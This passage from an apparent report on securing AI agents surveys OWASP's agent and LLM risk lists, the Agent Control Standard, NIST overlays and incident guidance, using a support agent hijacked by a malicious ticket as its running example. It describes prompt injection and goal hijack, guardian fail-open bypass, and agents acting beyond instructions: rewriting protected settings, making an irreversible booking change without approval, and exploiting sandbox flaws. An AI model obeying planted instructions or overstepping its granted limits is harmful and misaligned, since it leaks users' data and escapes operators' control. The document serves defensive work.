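The maintainers could instead call it an application bug, because the shop gave the agent access to other customers' messages, allowed any recipient and ignored an available safeguard. The shop should then fix its own program, but there would be no advisory because nobody else installs it.

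The leak could also count as no bug, because the model followed text in its prompt, the framework passed on the call, and the email server delivered the message, all as documented. A policy that excludes prompt injection by itself would let the maintainers close the report, even though the customers' messages had leaked.

If the shop had turned approval on and the framework had skipped it for some calls, the report would concern a broken safeguard, which all three policies in the table would cover. Lusk found similar flaws in several frameworks, where the visual editor enforced a restriction but the underlying program did not.

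A clean dependency scan would not alert another organization to the default, so the organization would have to read the framework's documentation and security policy to find it. Some LangChain repositories also include a `THREAT_MODEL.md` file that lists the risks the maintainers have accepted.

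## OWASP guidance for agents

Maintainers and researchers need shared names for the risks of an unsafe default, even when they disagree about it. Many take those names from OWASP, the nonprofit foundation behind CycloneDX. OWASP is best known for its list of the ten most serious security risks in web applications, and it now publishes similar lists for language models and agents.

### How OWASP writes its lists

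Volunteers write the lists by proposing risks, commenting on drafts and ranking the risks. More than 100 researchers, practitioners and companies contributed to the agent list over more than a year, according to OWASP (2025). A review board then evaluated the list, with members from NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute for AI.

The lists are voluntary. Security vendors have a large part in the work: OWASP (2026) names F5 and WitnessAI among the project's new sponsors, and employees of other vendors helped write or review the lists. These companies see many attacks, so their knowledge is useful, but they also benefit when a list emphasizes risks that their products address.

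### The Top 10 for Agentic Applications

OWASP released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. One of its principles is "least agency", which the security company Aikido summarises as granting an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. Least agency adds to least privilege, which limits what the shop's support agent can access, by also limiting what the agent may do by itself. For example, the shop might let the agent draft replies to complaints but have staff send them.

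The table lists the ten risks with the nearest conventional control for each. The last two columns are an interpretation, not part of OWASP's list. "Altered" means the control helps only after someone extends it to prompts, tools, memory or the agent's decisions. "Absent" means no conventional control prevents the problem, although some limit the damage.

| Risk | What goes wrong | Nearest conventional control | State |
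|---|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | Planted text changes what the agent is trying to do | None that separates instructions from data | Absent |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The agent uses a permitted tool harmfully | Least privilege, extended to the arguments of each call | Altered |
| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | The agent acts with leaked, inherited or overly broad access | Access management for service accounts | Unchanged |
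| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | Someone has compromised a component that the agent loads | Dependency scanning, SBOMs and signatures | Unchanged for packages, altered for prompts and tools |
| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | Text leads the agent to run an attacker's code | Sandboxing and static analysis | Sandboxing unchanged, static analysis altered |
| ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | Planted text stays in memory and affects later work | Separation of users' data | Altered |
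| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | An agent acts on a forged message from another agent | Authenticated and signed messages | Unchanged |
| ASI08 Cascading Failures | One error spreads through a series of automated steps | Circuit breakers, which stop calls to a failing service | Altered |
| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | A convincing explanation leads a person to approve something harmful | Human approval | Altered |
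| ASI10 Rogue Agents | The agent pursues aims of its own or conceals its actions | None that removes the cause | Absent |

Some of these controls need very little change. *The OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, by the agent security vendor Zenity, recommends treating an agent's identity like a privileged service account, which most large companies already know how to manage. A circuit breaker needs more adaptation because it normally reacts to repeated error messages, while an agent that passes on a false answer usually reports success.

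*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, the launch post by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, links six of the ten risks to a named incident, such as a code execution flaw in AutoGPT for ASI05. It describes all ten as risks that early users of agents have already experienced, but it names no incident for the other four, which include cascading failures and forged messages between agents, so it gives less support for those.

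The entries also overlap. If a malicious ticket makes the shop's agent email customers' messages to a stranger, the attack begins as goal hijack (ASI01) and continues as tool misuse (ASI02). If the agent had broader access than it needed, ASI03 applies as well. This overlap is harmless when discussing how to prevent the attack, but two companies counting incidents by category could get different totals from the same events.

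### Supply chain, where most old controls apply

The supply chain entry has nine groups of mitigations. The first group consists of signing manifests, prompts and tool definitions, requiring SBOMs and AI BOMs, keeping an inventory of AI components, and using curated registries. Almost all of this is established practice for software packages.

The shop can apply it to the libraries behind its delivery script without any new tools, using a lock file and a dependency scanner. The shop can treat SKILL.md nearly the same way, because a digital signature works on text files as well as programs. The agent's program would check the signature and hash before loading the skill and refuse a file that had changed.

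The old controls don't help a team judge what a skill contains. A signature shows who published the skill and that nobody has altered it since. With a library, the team can then look up the version in a list of known vulnerabilities. No comparable list exists for instructions written in prose, so someone has to read them or trust that the registry has done so.

Zenity describes models, tools, MCP servers and prompt templates as a live supply chain, so the program has to repeat a check made in the build pipeline whenever it connects to the email server.

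### Goal hijack, where few old controls apply

OWASP's example of goal hijack is EchoLeak, in which hidden prompts made an AI assistant leak data without the user noticing. The shop's malicious ticket works the same way, and most of the shop's conventional controls would miss it. A dependency scanner finds nothing because the ticket is not a package, and a secrets scanner finds nothing because the ticket contains no key. The hash of the system prompt in the agent BOM still matches because the attacker did not change the system prompt. Static analysis can show that text from a ticket may influence `send_email`, but the shop built the agent to work that way.

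*Operationalizing the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Trent, 2026) translates the entry into specific controls. One is to keep system instructions separate from outside data and to treat all retrieved or user-supplied text as untrusted until it has passed validation. Ordinary input validation works for a tracking number, because the program can reject anything except letters and digits. But a complaint about a late parcel can contain any sentence, including a request to forward messages, and no fixed format distinguishes harmless requests from harmful ones.

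Keeping instructions apart from data is no easier, because models do not enforce that boundary, as David C points out.

The most dependable protections therefore fall under other OWASP entries. Limits on who an agent can email, narrow access to customer records and a sandbox all reduce the harm from a successful hijack (ASI01), but they don't make one less likely.

### Incident data in the 2026 LLM Top 10

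OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications is older and covers any program built on a language model, including a chatbot with no tools. OWASP published the third version on 4 August 2026, according to SC Media. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the new order:

1. Prompt injection
2. Sensitive information disclosure
3. Excessive agency
4. Supply chain risks
5. Data and model poisoning
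6. Unbounded consumption
7. Misinformation
8. Hidden context exposure
9. Vector and embedding weaknesses
10. Improper output handling

Earlier versions of the ranking relied on practitioners' judgment alone. For this version, the project collected 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. Automatic classifiers found enough detail in 6,639 of them (86%) to assign a category, as project founder Steve Wilson told ReversingLabs. The final ranking weights the practitioners' vote at 75% and the incident data at 25%, according to CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI*.

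Practitioners voted prompt injection first, but it would have dropped out of the top ten based on incident records alone. OWASP attributes the gap to a "defense effect", meaning that years of mitigation work have prevented many attacks from succeeding.

Recent models resist simple attacks better than older ones, which may partly explain the low count of prompt injection flaws. But vulnerability databases also record prompt injection poorly, because of how they label flaws and because the projects' own policies exclude many reports. We would therefore expect a low count even if attacks were common, which is a good reason for OWASP to have given the data only a quarter of the weight.

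Excessive agency, meaning too much access or autonomy, rose from sixth place to third in OWASP's ranking. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that practitioners thought the threat had grown considerably. In OWASP's announcement, Michael Bargury of Zenity calls it the risk on which the vote and the incident records agree most clearly. Zenity sells protection against this risk, but the agreement is still better evidence than a vote alone. It doesn't show that individual agents have become more dangerous, because incidents would also increase if more companies used agents with real tools.

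Improper output handling is now last on the list, down from fifth in 2025. This means passing a model's output to another program, such as a shell or a database, without checking it. It is still worth scanning for, because it was the most common cause of the vulnerabilities that Shen and colleagues studied, and static analysis is better suited to it than to most other flaws on the list.

### How the Agent Control Standard works

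In the September announcement, Wilson advised companies to assume that an AI system will sometimes fail or be fooled, and to put enforceable controls on what it can do. A company with agents from several vendors currently has to configure such controls separately for each product. The Agent Control Standard (ACS) is meant to give these controls a common interface. Forkast reports that Zenity developed the standard and launched it in May 2026 under an open-source licence. OWASP announced in September that it had received the standard as a donation. Microsoft's Agent Control Specification, part of its Agent Governance Toolkit, is a separate project with the same abbreviation.

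Pillar Security's *Standardizing the control plane for AI agents* describes three layers: instrument, trace and inspect. The instrument layer consists of hooks, which are fixed points where the agent's program pauses and sends a description of its next step to a separate program called a Guardian Agent. The guardian can be a simple program with fixed rules. Version 0.1.0 of the *Agent Control Standard* defines 16 hooks and five replies. The guardian can allow, deny or modify the step, or reply "ask" or "defer" when it cannot decide at once.

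OWASP's *Supported hooks* explains the first three replies for the closely matching *Agent Observability Standard*. For one of the shop's tickets, some of the hooks could work like this:

| Hook | When the program pauses | What the shop's guardian might do |
|---|---|---|
| `agentTrigger` | A ticket has arrived, but the agent has not started | Deny a ticket from a blocked sender |
| `toolCallRequest` | The model has requested `send_email`, but the program has not made the call | Deny any recipient except the customer |
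| `toolCallResult` | The delivery script has finished, but its output is not yet in the prompt | Modify the output to remove a printed key |
| `memoryStore` | The agent is about to save text for later | Deny the saving of another customer's details |
| `agentResponse` | The answer is ready, but the program has not sent it | Modify the answer to remove an internal address |

As with Progent, the guardian is only as good as its rules. The order of the hooks also matters, because denying a tool's result keeps it out of the prompt but cannot undo what the tool has already done, such as sending an email.

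The trace layer records each step and the guardian's decision in formats that existing monitoring systems can read. Within a session, the standard also links the entries in a chain of hashes. If *eᵢ* is an entry and *hᵢ₋₁* is the previous hash, then

*hᵢ* = SHA-256(*eᵢ* ‖ *hᵢ₋₁*)

where ‖ means that the program joins the two before hashing them. Anyone who later deletes or edits an entry changes every hash after it. In the basic version, an entry need only contain information about the step, such as its type. An optional extension adds a hash of the full request, without which the chain might not reveal that someone had changed the recipient of an email in the log.

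The inspect layer supplies an agent BOM at the start of each session, before the agent handles any content. Another extension requires a new message whenever a component changes during the session. If the operator of the email server added a `delete_message` tool, the guardian would receive a message and could refuse the change. This would solve much of the problem of outdated inventories, provided the agent's program detects and reports the new tool.

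A product can conform to the standard by implementing only its core, which requires hooks for the start and end of a session, the incoming message or event, each tool request and result, and the final response. Memory hooks are recommended. Tracing and inventories are optional profiles, so a buyer told that an agent "supports ACS" would need to ask which profiles it supports.

### Adapters and unfinished parts

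Version 0.1.0 is a public preview. Most of the working software is planned for later versions, according to the project's roadmap in a copy of the *Agent Control Standard* repository. Version 1 is to include a sample guardian and hooks for MCP clients, and version 2 is to include the software that converts agent inventories into CycloneDX and SPDX. Version 3 is to extend MCP so that it can carry a decision to deny or modify a request. The specification has since moved ahead of this plan in places. Version 0.1.0 already includes draft mappings for the inventory formats.

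Framework support is also at an early stage. In *Add adapters/ with Claude Code, Cursor, and NAT reference implementations* (bar-capsule, 2026), a contributor proposed adapters for two coding agents, Claude Code and Cursor, and for Nvidia's Agent Toolkit, a framework for building agents. The adapters connect through configuration, so developers do not have to change the agent's code. The proposal has no adapter for LangGraph, CrewAI or the OpenAI Agents SDK.

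A reviewer found serious faults in the first version. The adapters' messages did not follow the standard's format, but all 40 tests passed because the example guardian contained the same mistake. If the guardian returned a reply that the Claude Code or Cursor adapter did not recognise, the adapter let the action proceed. The products also limited what the adapters could do. For example, Claude Code's hook for new subagents cannot block them.

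The contributor then rebuilt the messages, tested them against the official format and made unknown replies block the action, but the proposal remained open. Such faults are normal in new software, and the review caught them before release, but the episode shows that a conformance claim needs an independent test.

If the guardian does not respond, the specification's default is to let the agent proceed and record that it did so. This keeps the shop's support desk running during an outage, but it also lets an attacker who can overload the guardian get past it. The shop would therefore do better to block `send_email` until the guardian responds.

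### From risk lists to tests

Critics object that risk lists provide a vocabulary but no pass-or-fail test. "Prevent goal hijack" is good advice, but an auditor cannot mark it as done. Trent similarly sees the practical challenge as turning the list into controls and ways to detect attacks.

Vendors can claim to cover an OWASP list on their own judgment. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* describes the risks and how the company's own product addresses them. Microsoft's *OWASP MCP Top 10* does the same for a Microsoft toolkit, but warns that the comparison is a self-assessment, not a certification or an outside audit. OWASP's MCP list was still at version 0.1 and in pilot testing when Microsoft made the comparison.

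OWASP answers the criticism with a separate document, the Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS). Its stable version is 1.0, and work on 1.01 has begun. OWASP intends the Top 10 lists for "awareness" and AISVS for detailed controls. AISVS contains 191 requirements, each meant to be testable, in 12 chapters, including one on agents and one on MCP.

The requirements have three levels. Level 1 applies to every AI system, Level 2 to systems that face customers or process personal data, and Level 3 to critical infrastructure and similar uses. The shop's agent reads customers' messages, so Level 2 would be the appropriate target. Each requirement has a permanent reference within its version, so the shop can cite `v1.0-C9.4.3` ("Verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule.") in a contract with a supplier.

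An auditor can check this by asking for the schedule and the dates of recent changes. Beard, in *OWASP AISVS 1.0*, welcomes the standard as practical and testable. That description is fair for a requirement like this one, although Beard works for an assurance firm, which has a commercial interest in standards it can test against. But a supplier that replaced its keys every ten years would also pass, because the wording doesn't set a maximum interval, so the shop would have to add one.

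AISVS therefore addresses part of the criticism, because an organisation can use it to check whether a control exists, which a Top 10 list does not allow. Requirements for the model's behaviour are much harder to write, since nobody can verify that a model will never follow a planted instruction. For each requirement, OWASP's accompanying wiki lists open research questions and describes how mature the available tools are, so an organisation can see where a test is likely to be weak.

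Another OWASP project, the Agent Security Regression Harness, tests an agent's behaviour directly. Developers define scenarios and check whether the agent fails against known threats, according to SC Media's *Inside the OWASP Agent Security Regression Harness Project*. The shop could submit a ticket that asks for other customers' messages and count the test as failed if the agent calls `send_email` with an outside address. It could repeat the test whenever it changes the model or prompt. A pass would apply only to the tickets tested, so an attacker might still succeed with a different one.

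## NIST guidance for agents

A US government agency that runs a support agent has to secure it according to NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, whether or not it also follows the OWASP lists. The catalogue is much older than agent frameworks. NIST plans to adapt it to agents but has not yet published a draft of that adaptation, so most government advice on agents is in other documents.

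### The SP 800-53 catalogue

SP 800-53 (*Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*) sorts its controls into 20 families, each with a two-letter code. AC-6, for example, is the sixth control in the access control family. Many controls have optional enhancements that make the basic requirement stricter. SA-11 requires developers to test their software, and its enhancement SA-11(1) adds static analysis.

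The controls are meant for any kind of system, so NIST leaves blanks for details that differ between organisations. IA-5, for instance, requires an organisation to replace keys and passwords after a period it chooses. As with the similar requirement in OWASP's AISVS, the period has no upper limit unless someone with authority over the organisation sets one.

Few organisations need the whole catalogue, so NIST publishes three baselines, or starting sets of controls, for systems where a breach would do limited, serious or severe harm. The lowest baseline omits AC-6 (least privilege) and SA-11.

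The Federal Information Security Modernization Act requires federal agencies, and contractors that run systems for them, to use SP 800-53. Cloud providers that sell to agencies meet the same controls through FedRAMP, the government's approval programme for cloud services. A company that hosts agents for federal customers would therefore have to comply, but the shop would not.

Others can use the catalogue voluntarily. According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, many organisations already do, and have procedures for planning and assessing the controls. Some industries also have their own supervisors. The US bank regulator OCC (2026) has given its examiners a framework that covers banks' use of AI, including in customer service, and sets risk tiers for agents. A bank that ran the shop's agent could expect examiners to ask about human approval, suppliers and record-keeping.

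### What an overlay changes

A control overlay adjusts the catalogue for one kind of system. It can select controls, change their wording, add guidance and set values that the catalogue leaves open. An overlay for agents could add AC-6 to the lowest baseline or set a maximum lifetime for an agent's keys. It would not create a new legal duty by itself, since an agency or its overseers would still have to adopt it.

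In event slides from September 2025, *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems*, NIST predicted that the controls for AI would "largely be similar" to those for any software. The notice for the same event (NIST, 2025) lists concerns specific to AI, such as model integrity, the origin of data and resistance to attack. These are mostly about models and their data, but an agent overlay would also have to deal with tools, skills and permissions.

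### The overlay project since August 2025

NIST released a concept paper for the project on 14 August 2025. The idea came from participants in a workshop on NIST's Cyber AI Profile, according to *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* (NIST, 2025). NIST proposed five overlays, one each for generative AI assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers.

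The proposed agent overlays are based initially on agents that work inside an organisation. DHInsights gives office copilots and coding assistants as examples of single agents, and ExecutiveGov mentions a copilot that creates calendar entries. The main danger for the shop's agent comes from reading strangers' messages, and an overlay written for an office copilot might not cover it.

NIST started with predictive AI. In January 2026, it published an annotated outline for systems that make forecasts or classifications, such as software that screens job applications, and asked for comments by 13 February to use in a first public draft. Predictive systems do not normally choose tools, so the outline is of limited use for agents.

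NIST has not published either agent overlay since. Its project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still listed both as proposed when NIST updated it on 20 October 2026. The only overlay text on the page was the predictive AI outline from January.

The October update changed the project's name from COSAiS (Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems) to COSIS (Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems). The reason was an executive order of 29 September, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which directed federal agencies to write "super intelligence" and "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". On the project page, the new term covers the same systems as before, including software that screens job applications, and does not imply superhuman ability.

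The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. Existing legal definitions stayed the same for the time being, according to Dickey in *AI by any other name?*. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found in December that some agencies still wrote "AI".

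The renaming changed no security requirement, but it makes the guidance harder to find. NIST did not revise its earlier publications, so searches for "AI agent" and "SI agent" return different documents. SP 800-53 also already uses "SI" for its System and Information Integrity family, which includes SI-10, a control for validating input to any system.

### Five controls applied to the support agent

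NIST has not published any wording for an agent overlay, so the table and the suggestions after it are only illustrative. They treat the shop as if it had to comply with SP 800-53.

| Control | What carries over | What needs new wording |
|---|---|---|
| AC-6, least privilege | Narrow access for the agent and its delivery script | Whose access sets the limit when a stranger's ticket starts the task |
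| CM-8, component inventory | The framework, libraries and delivery script | Prompts, skills and tool definitions from outside servers |
| RA-5, vulnerability scanning | Scans of libraries and ordinary settings | Which changes require a new check when no one has reported a flaw |
| SA-11, developer testing | Tests and static analysis of the code | How often to repeat a test of the model and how many failures to accept |
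| IA-5, credential management | Replacement, revocation and protection of keys | Keys that reach the prompt, tool output or memory |

AC-6 already covers programs that act on behalf of a user, but the support agent acts for two people: Maria, who authorised it to send email, and Lena, whose ticket started the task. If Maria's access sets the limit, the agent may read every customer's messages. An overlay could instead limit an agent handling an outsider's request to the records that person is entitled to see. An auditor could test this rule by using one customer's account to request another customer's messages.

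**CM-8** lets each organisation decide what to record about a component, so the shop could add a hash of the system prompt without any change to the control. Outside tools are harder to cover because CM-8 avoids double counting by leaving out components that belong to another system, which would exclude the email server. But the server's description of `send_email` goes into the shop's own prompt and can influence the model. New wording could require the shop to record the tool definition without recording the server as its own. It would also have to require the shop to compare the current definition with the recorded one at every connection, because a quarterly review would catch changes too late.

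**RA-5** requires scans at regular intervals and whenever someone reports a new vulnerability that could affect the system. This works for the parcel-tracking library, but the shop is unlikely to learn from a CVE record that its copy of SKILL.md contains a harmful sentence. Several frameworks' policies also exclude reports that show only prompt injection. An overlay could therefore require a new check after any change to the model, prompt, skills or tools.

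RA-5 also requires organisations to fix confirmed flaws within a period they choose. Attackers could reach few of the vulnerable libraries on ClawHub, so an overlay could allow more time to fix flaws they can't reach.

**SA-11** fits ordinary code well, and an overlay could make static analysis compulsory by selecting SA-11(1), which none of NIST's baselines includes. Tests of the model's behaviour are different because the same ticket can fail to mislead the agent once and succeed the next time. Suppose the shop submits one malicious ticket *n* times, under the same conditions, and the attack never succeeds. With 95% confidence, the true success rate *p* is then at most

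*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

After 100 clean runs, the attack might still succeed up to 3% of the time. The shop would need about 3,000 clean runs to lower that limit to 0.1%, and the result would apply only to that ticket and that version of the agent. An overlay would have to add blanks to SA-11 for the number of runs and the highest acceptable success rate.

Even a long test cannot cover every ticket that someone might write. In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that extends Kurt Gödel's reasoning about the limits of formal systems to AI. NIST presents the proof as support for continuous monitoring and updating. For the shop, this would mean testing the agent before release and checking where its emails go afterwards.

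**IA-5** has an enhancement, IA-5(7), that forbids unencrypted, unchanging keys in applications and other stored files. The shop's email key breaks this rule as written. The delivery script that prints the carrier's key does not, because the script contains only the key's name. IA-5 also generally requires protecting keys from disclosure, but an auditor who inspects only files would miss the printed key. New wording could explicitly bar keys from prompts, tool output, saved conversations and agent memory. NIST's separate project on agent identity may eventually show how to replace such keys with short-lived tokens.

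All five controls keep their main requirements, which supports NIST's prediction that most controls will be familiar. The five controls lack definitions of what counts as a component, a vulnerability or a passed test. These definitions would add little text, but without them two auditors could reach opposite conclusions about the same agent.

The NIST SP 800-53 catalogue has no control that could make a model separate instructions from data. The nearest is AC-4, which restricts where information may flow. A shop could use it to block its agent from emailing one customer's data to anyone else.

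### Secure development, the Cyber AI Profile and agent standards

Until the overlays appear, organisations can draw on several other documents and projects. They differ in status as well as subject.

| Document or project | Date | Status | Main users |
|---|---|---|---|
| SP 800-218A, secure development of AI models | July 2024 | Final | Companies that build models or put them into software |
| Cyber AI Profile | December 2025 | Draft | Security managers |
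| AI Agent Standards Initiative | February 2026 | Under way, with standards planned | Developers and standards bodies |
| Joint guidance from six allied agencies | May 2026 | Final | Organisations that build or run agents |
| Incident practices | October 2026 | Final (version 1.0) | Organisations that train or test very capable agents |
| Attack taxonomy | November 2026 | Draft | Developers, assessors and authors of standards |
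| Overlays for single and multiple agents | No date | Planned | Organisations that use SP 800-53 |

SP 800-218A extends NIST's Secure Software Development Framework to AI models. It identifies the parts of a model most important to security and describes how to protect them. It also adds a check on the integrity of training data, which has no counterpart in ordinary programming. The document covers integrating a model into other software but not operating that software, so it applies more to the shop's model provider than to the shop. The planned overlay for AI developers would link the document's practices to SP 800-53 controls.

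The Cyber AI Profile applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The framework lists outcomes, such as access permissions that follow least privilege, while SP 800-53 lists the controls that produce them. The profile covers protecting AI systems, using AI for defence, and countering attacks that use AI. A manager can use it to set priorities, but would still need the controls to tell staff what to do.

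The AI Agent Standards Initiative is a NIST programme that supports industry standards and open protocols for agents, along with research on agent security and identity. It sets no rules for the shop to comply with, but if it succeeds, the shop may one day be able to choose an MCP server that meets a recognised standard.

### Joint guidance from six allied agencies

The most detailed government advice on agents so far comes from CISA, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, rather than from NIST. CISA (2026) announced the joint guidance on 1 May 2026. Like NIST's guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) starts from the position that organisations should handle the security of agents within their existing security programmes.

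One of its scenarios closely resembles the shop. An organisation has an agent that sorts support tickets and looks up account information. Without a thorough review, the organisation adds a scheduling component from another company and gives it broad access at start-up. An attacker takes over the component. Because the agent relies on stored permission decisions, the attacker can use account functions that should require a new check each time, and then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

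The agencies recommend checking identity and permission for every request at one central point. They want each agent to have its own cryptographic identity, and credentials that expire when the job is complete. These measures would have stopped much of the attack in the scenario but, like short-lived tokens, would do less against a malicious ticket. The agencies also recommend filters for prompt injection, but expect input controls to be only a partial defence.

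The agencies' advice on components is close to the controls in SP 800-53 but more specific to agents. They advise organisations to keep a registry of trusted components and restrict agents to approved versions of approved tools. For SBOMs, the guidance refers to CISA's 2025 minimum elements, and CISA has since issued the 2026 version. The agencies also want tool descriptions in a standard format without persuasive language, because agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often. An ordinary component inventory would not reveal this problem, because a tool's description can be made manipulative without changing its code.

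Another recommendation is that agents must not be able to change their own privileges. OpenClaw broke this rule because its model could rewrite settings that the software was supposed to protect.

The advice on human approval is harder to apply. The agencies want system designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions need approval. That is sensible, since an attacker could otherwise persuade the agent that no approval is necessary. But their examples of actions that need approval include "network egress", which means sending any data out of the network. Taken literally, this would require the shop's staff to approve every reply to a customer. That could make the shop less safe, given how few dangerous commands people rejected in Anthropic's experiment.

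The agencies are stricter than NIST about whether to use an agent. They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and to prioritise containment and the ability to undo mistakes over efficiency. Under this advice, the shop's agent could probably answer a question about a parcel's delivery date, but probably not a complaint that includes a medical reason for a return. The shop cannot know which it has received until a person or program has read the ticket. It could use a simple program to give the agent only tickets submitted through a delivery form, but customers may type anything into that form too.

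A case in Australia shows why the agencies care about undoing mistakes. Without approval, an AI assistant changed a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed, according to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026). It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse the change. Less than three weeks before the case became public, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) had recommended live monitoring and a way to halt agents. Either might have limited the damage, but a booking system rule that stopped customers from editing each other's places would have been more dependable.

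### Incident practices from NIST, NSA and CISA

In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which sets out ten voluntary practices for dealing with agents that exceed their instructions, from preparation to public reporting. It is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate very capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. gHale (2026), in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, adds that the practices are aimed especially at unreleased models and models with reduced safeguards. The practices may also suit companies that deploy such agents.

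The document introduces the term "SI control incident" for cases where an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the limits its operator set on its task or on human oversight. An attacker's instructions count as instructions, so if a malicious ticket makes the support agent send ten customers' messages to a stranger, the agencies would treat that as an ordinary cybersecurity incident, for which NIST has older guidance in SP 800-61. But if the agent found the parcel carrier's key during a lookup and used it, unprompted, to change a delivery address, that could be a control incident.

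The repair depends on whether the agent was attacked or acted unprompted. After an attack, the shop needs to close the attacker's route; otherwise, it needs to look more closely at the model and its limits. At first the shop may see only an email that should not exist. It can tell the cases apart only if its logs contain the ticket, the tool results and the memory that the model received.

CISA and NSA helped write both documents, which makes the differences between them easier to attribute to their purpose.

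| Topic | Joint guidance, May 2026 | Incident practices, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main concern | Attackers, poor design and unexpected behaviour | Actions that nobody instructed |
| Permissions | A check for every request, with short-lived credentials | Access only to what the task needs |
| Network | Isolation and separation between agents | A strict list of permitted addresses, reached through a monitored gateway |
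| Components | Approved tools and versions, with SBOMs | Existing guidance on supply chains |
| People | Approval before high-impact actions | Drills, severity scores and a channel for outside reports |

In one of the October practices, the agencies go further than most advice on sandboxing and tell organisations to expect agents to frequently find and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities. A capable agent looking for a way to finish its task might use a folder that someone left open by mistake, whereas an ordinary program usually will not, because nobody wrote code to do so. A sandbox for a capable agent therefore needs its own tests, and the agencies recommend having both people and AI systems attack it before use. They would allow AI systems in these tests only where actions outside the agreed scope could not harm critical systems.

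NIST may also update SP 800-61, its guidance on ordinary incidents. In May, more than 400 people attended a workshop on incidents that involve AI. The final report, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which NIST published on 2 November, lists the update as future work, along with clearer responsibilities for model developers, deployers and users. Clearer responsibilities would help the shop, since the shop itself, the model provider, the framework's maintainer and the operator of the email server could each be responsible for its leaked messages.

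### A draft taxonomy of attacks on agents

A week after the workshop report, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy that focuses on attacks on agents and defences against them. The draft, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), continues an older NIST series on attacks against machine learning. NIST is accepting comments until 18 December 2026.

The taxonomy classifies attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage at which the attack takes place, and the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. The shop's malicious ticket is an attack on a language model after deployment. The attacker wants private data, can submit text that the agent will read, and needs to know little more than the address of the contact form. Someone who plants the same instruction in the delivery skill before the shop downloads it may have the same goal, but acts earlier and needs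 a way to publish or alter a skill. The shop can use this difference to decide where to put its defences. A signature on SKILL.md could reveal that someone had altered the skill, but it would not protect against the ticket.

OWASP's list for agents already covers both attacks, so the shop may end up with two names for each. According to *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), Apostol Vassilev, NIST's lead for adversarial AI and first author of the taxonomy, also sits on the review board for OWASP's work on agents. But the documents serve different purposes, since OWASP ranks ten risks by importance while NIST describes the attacks systematically.

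The draft also has a new index of attacks on agents, with entries that other documents and vulnerability databases can cite. If each GitHub advisory cited an entry, the shop could then filter its alerts for flaws that a malicious ticket might trigger.

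## Maturity models for agent security

OWASP's and NIST's documents describe which controls an organisation should have. A maturity model is a scale of levels for judging how developed an organisation's practices are. The two best-known models for software security are older than agent frameworks, and their levels mean quite different things.

### SAMM and BSIMM

The Software Assurance Maturity Model (SAMM), an OWASP project, prescribes steps for improving security across governance, design, implementation, verification and operations. It gives each practice a level from 0 to 3. Level 0 means no activity, level 1 an ad hoc start, level 2 more efficient and effective work, and level 3 mastery at scale. For secure builds, level 3 includes stopping a build that contains vulnerable dependencies. The shop might begin by occasionally scanning the delivery script's libraries, and later set its build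 pipeline to reject vulnerable ones.

The Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM), published by the security company Black Duck, records which security activities firms carry out. OWASP SAMM's *Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM) compared to Software Assurance Maturity Model* explains that BSIMM's levels show only how common an activity is. Firms often carry out level 1 activities and rarely carry out level 3 activities. If BSIMM added agent BOMs while few firms made them, they would start at level 3 and move to level 1 once most firms had them, although they would be just as useful as before.

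BSIMM16, the latest edition (Black Duck, 2026), draws on interviews at 111 organisations with about 91,200 applications between them. Nearly 30% more organisations produced SBOMs than in the previous edition. This increase doesn't show how common SBOMs are, since the number could have risen from 20 organisations to 26 or from 70 to 91.

Neither maturity model has a part devoted to agents. BSIMM16 is the first edition to leave the framework's structure unchanged, and most of the AI activities that Black Duck highlights concern AI-generated code. For example, 12% more organisations ranked risks to decide where such code is safe to deploy.

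SAMM does not mention AI, according to OWASP SAMM's *Navigating the AI Frontier* (2026). Its developers consider practices such as threat modelling and testing necessary for AI too. They plan to add guidance on prompt injection and links to OWASP's AI lists, but not to overhaul the structure. Keeping the structure is reasonable for a model meant to suit any technology. Until the guidance is added, though, a team could score well on testing without checking how its agent handles a ticket containing malicious instructions.

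In August 2025, OWASP released a separate AI Maturity Assessment (AIMA), derived from SAMM. Tripwire describes three levels for each AIMA domain, including data management and privacy. An organisation can answer a short questionnaire or undergo an audit that examines evidence.

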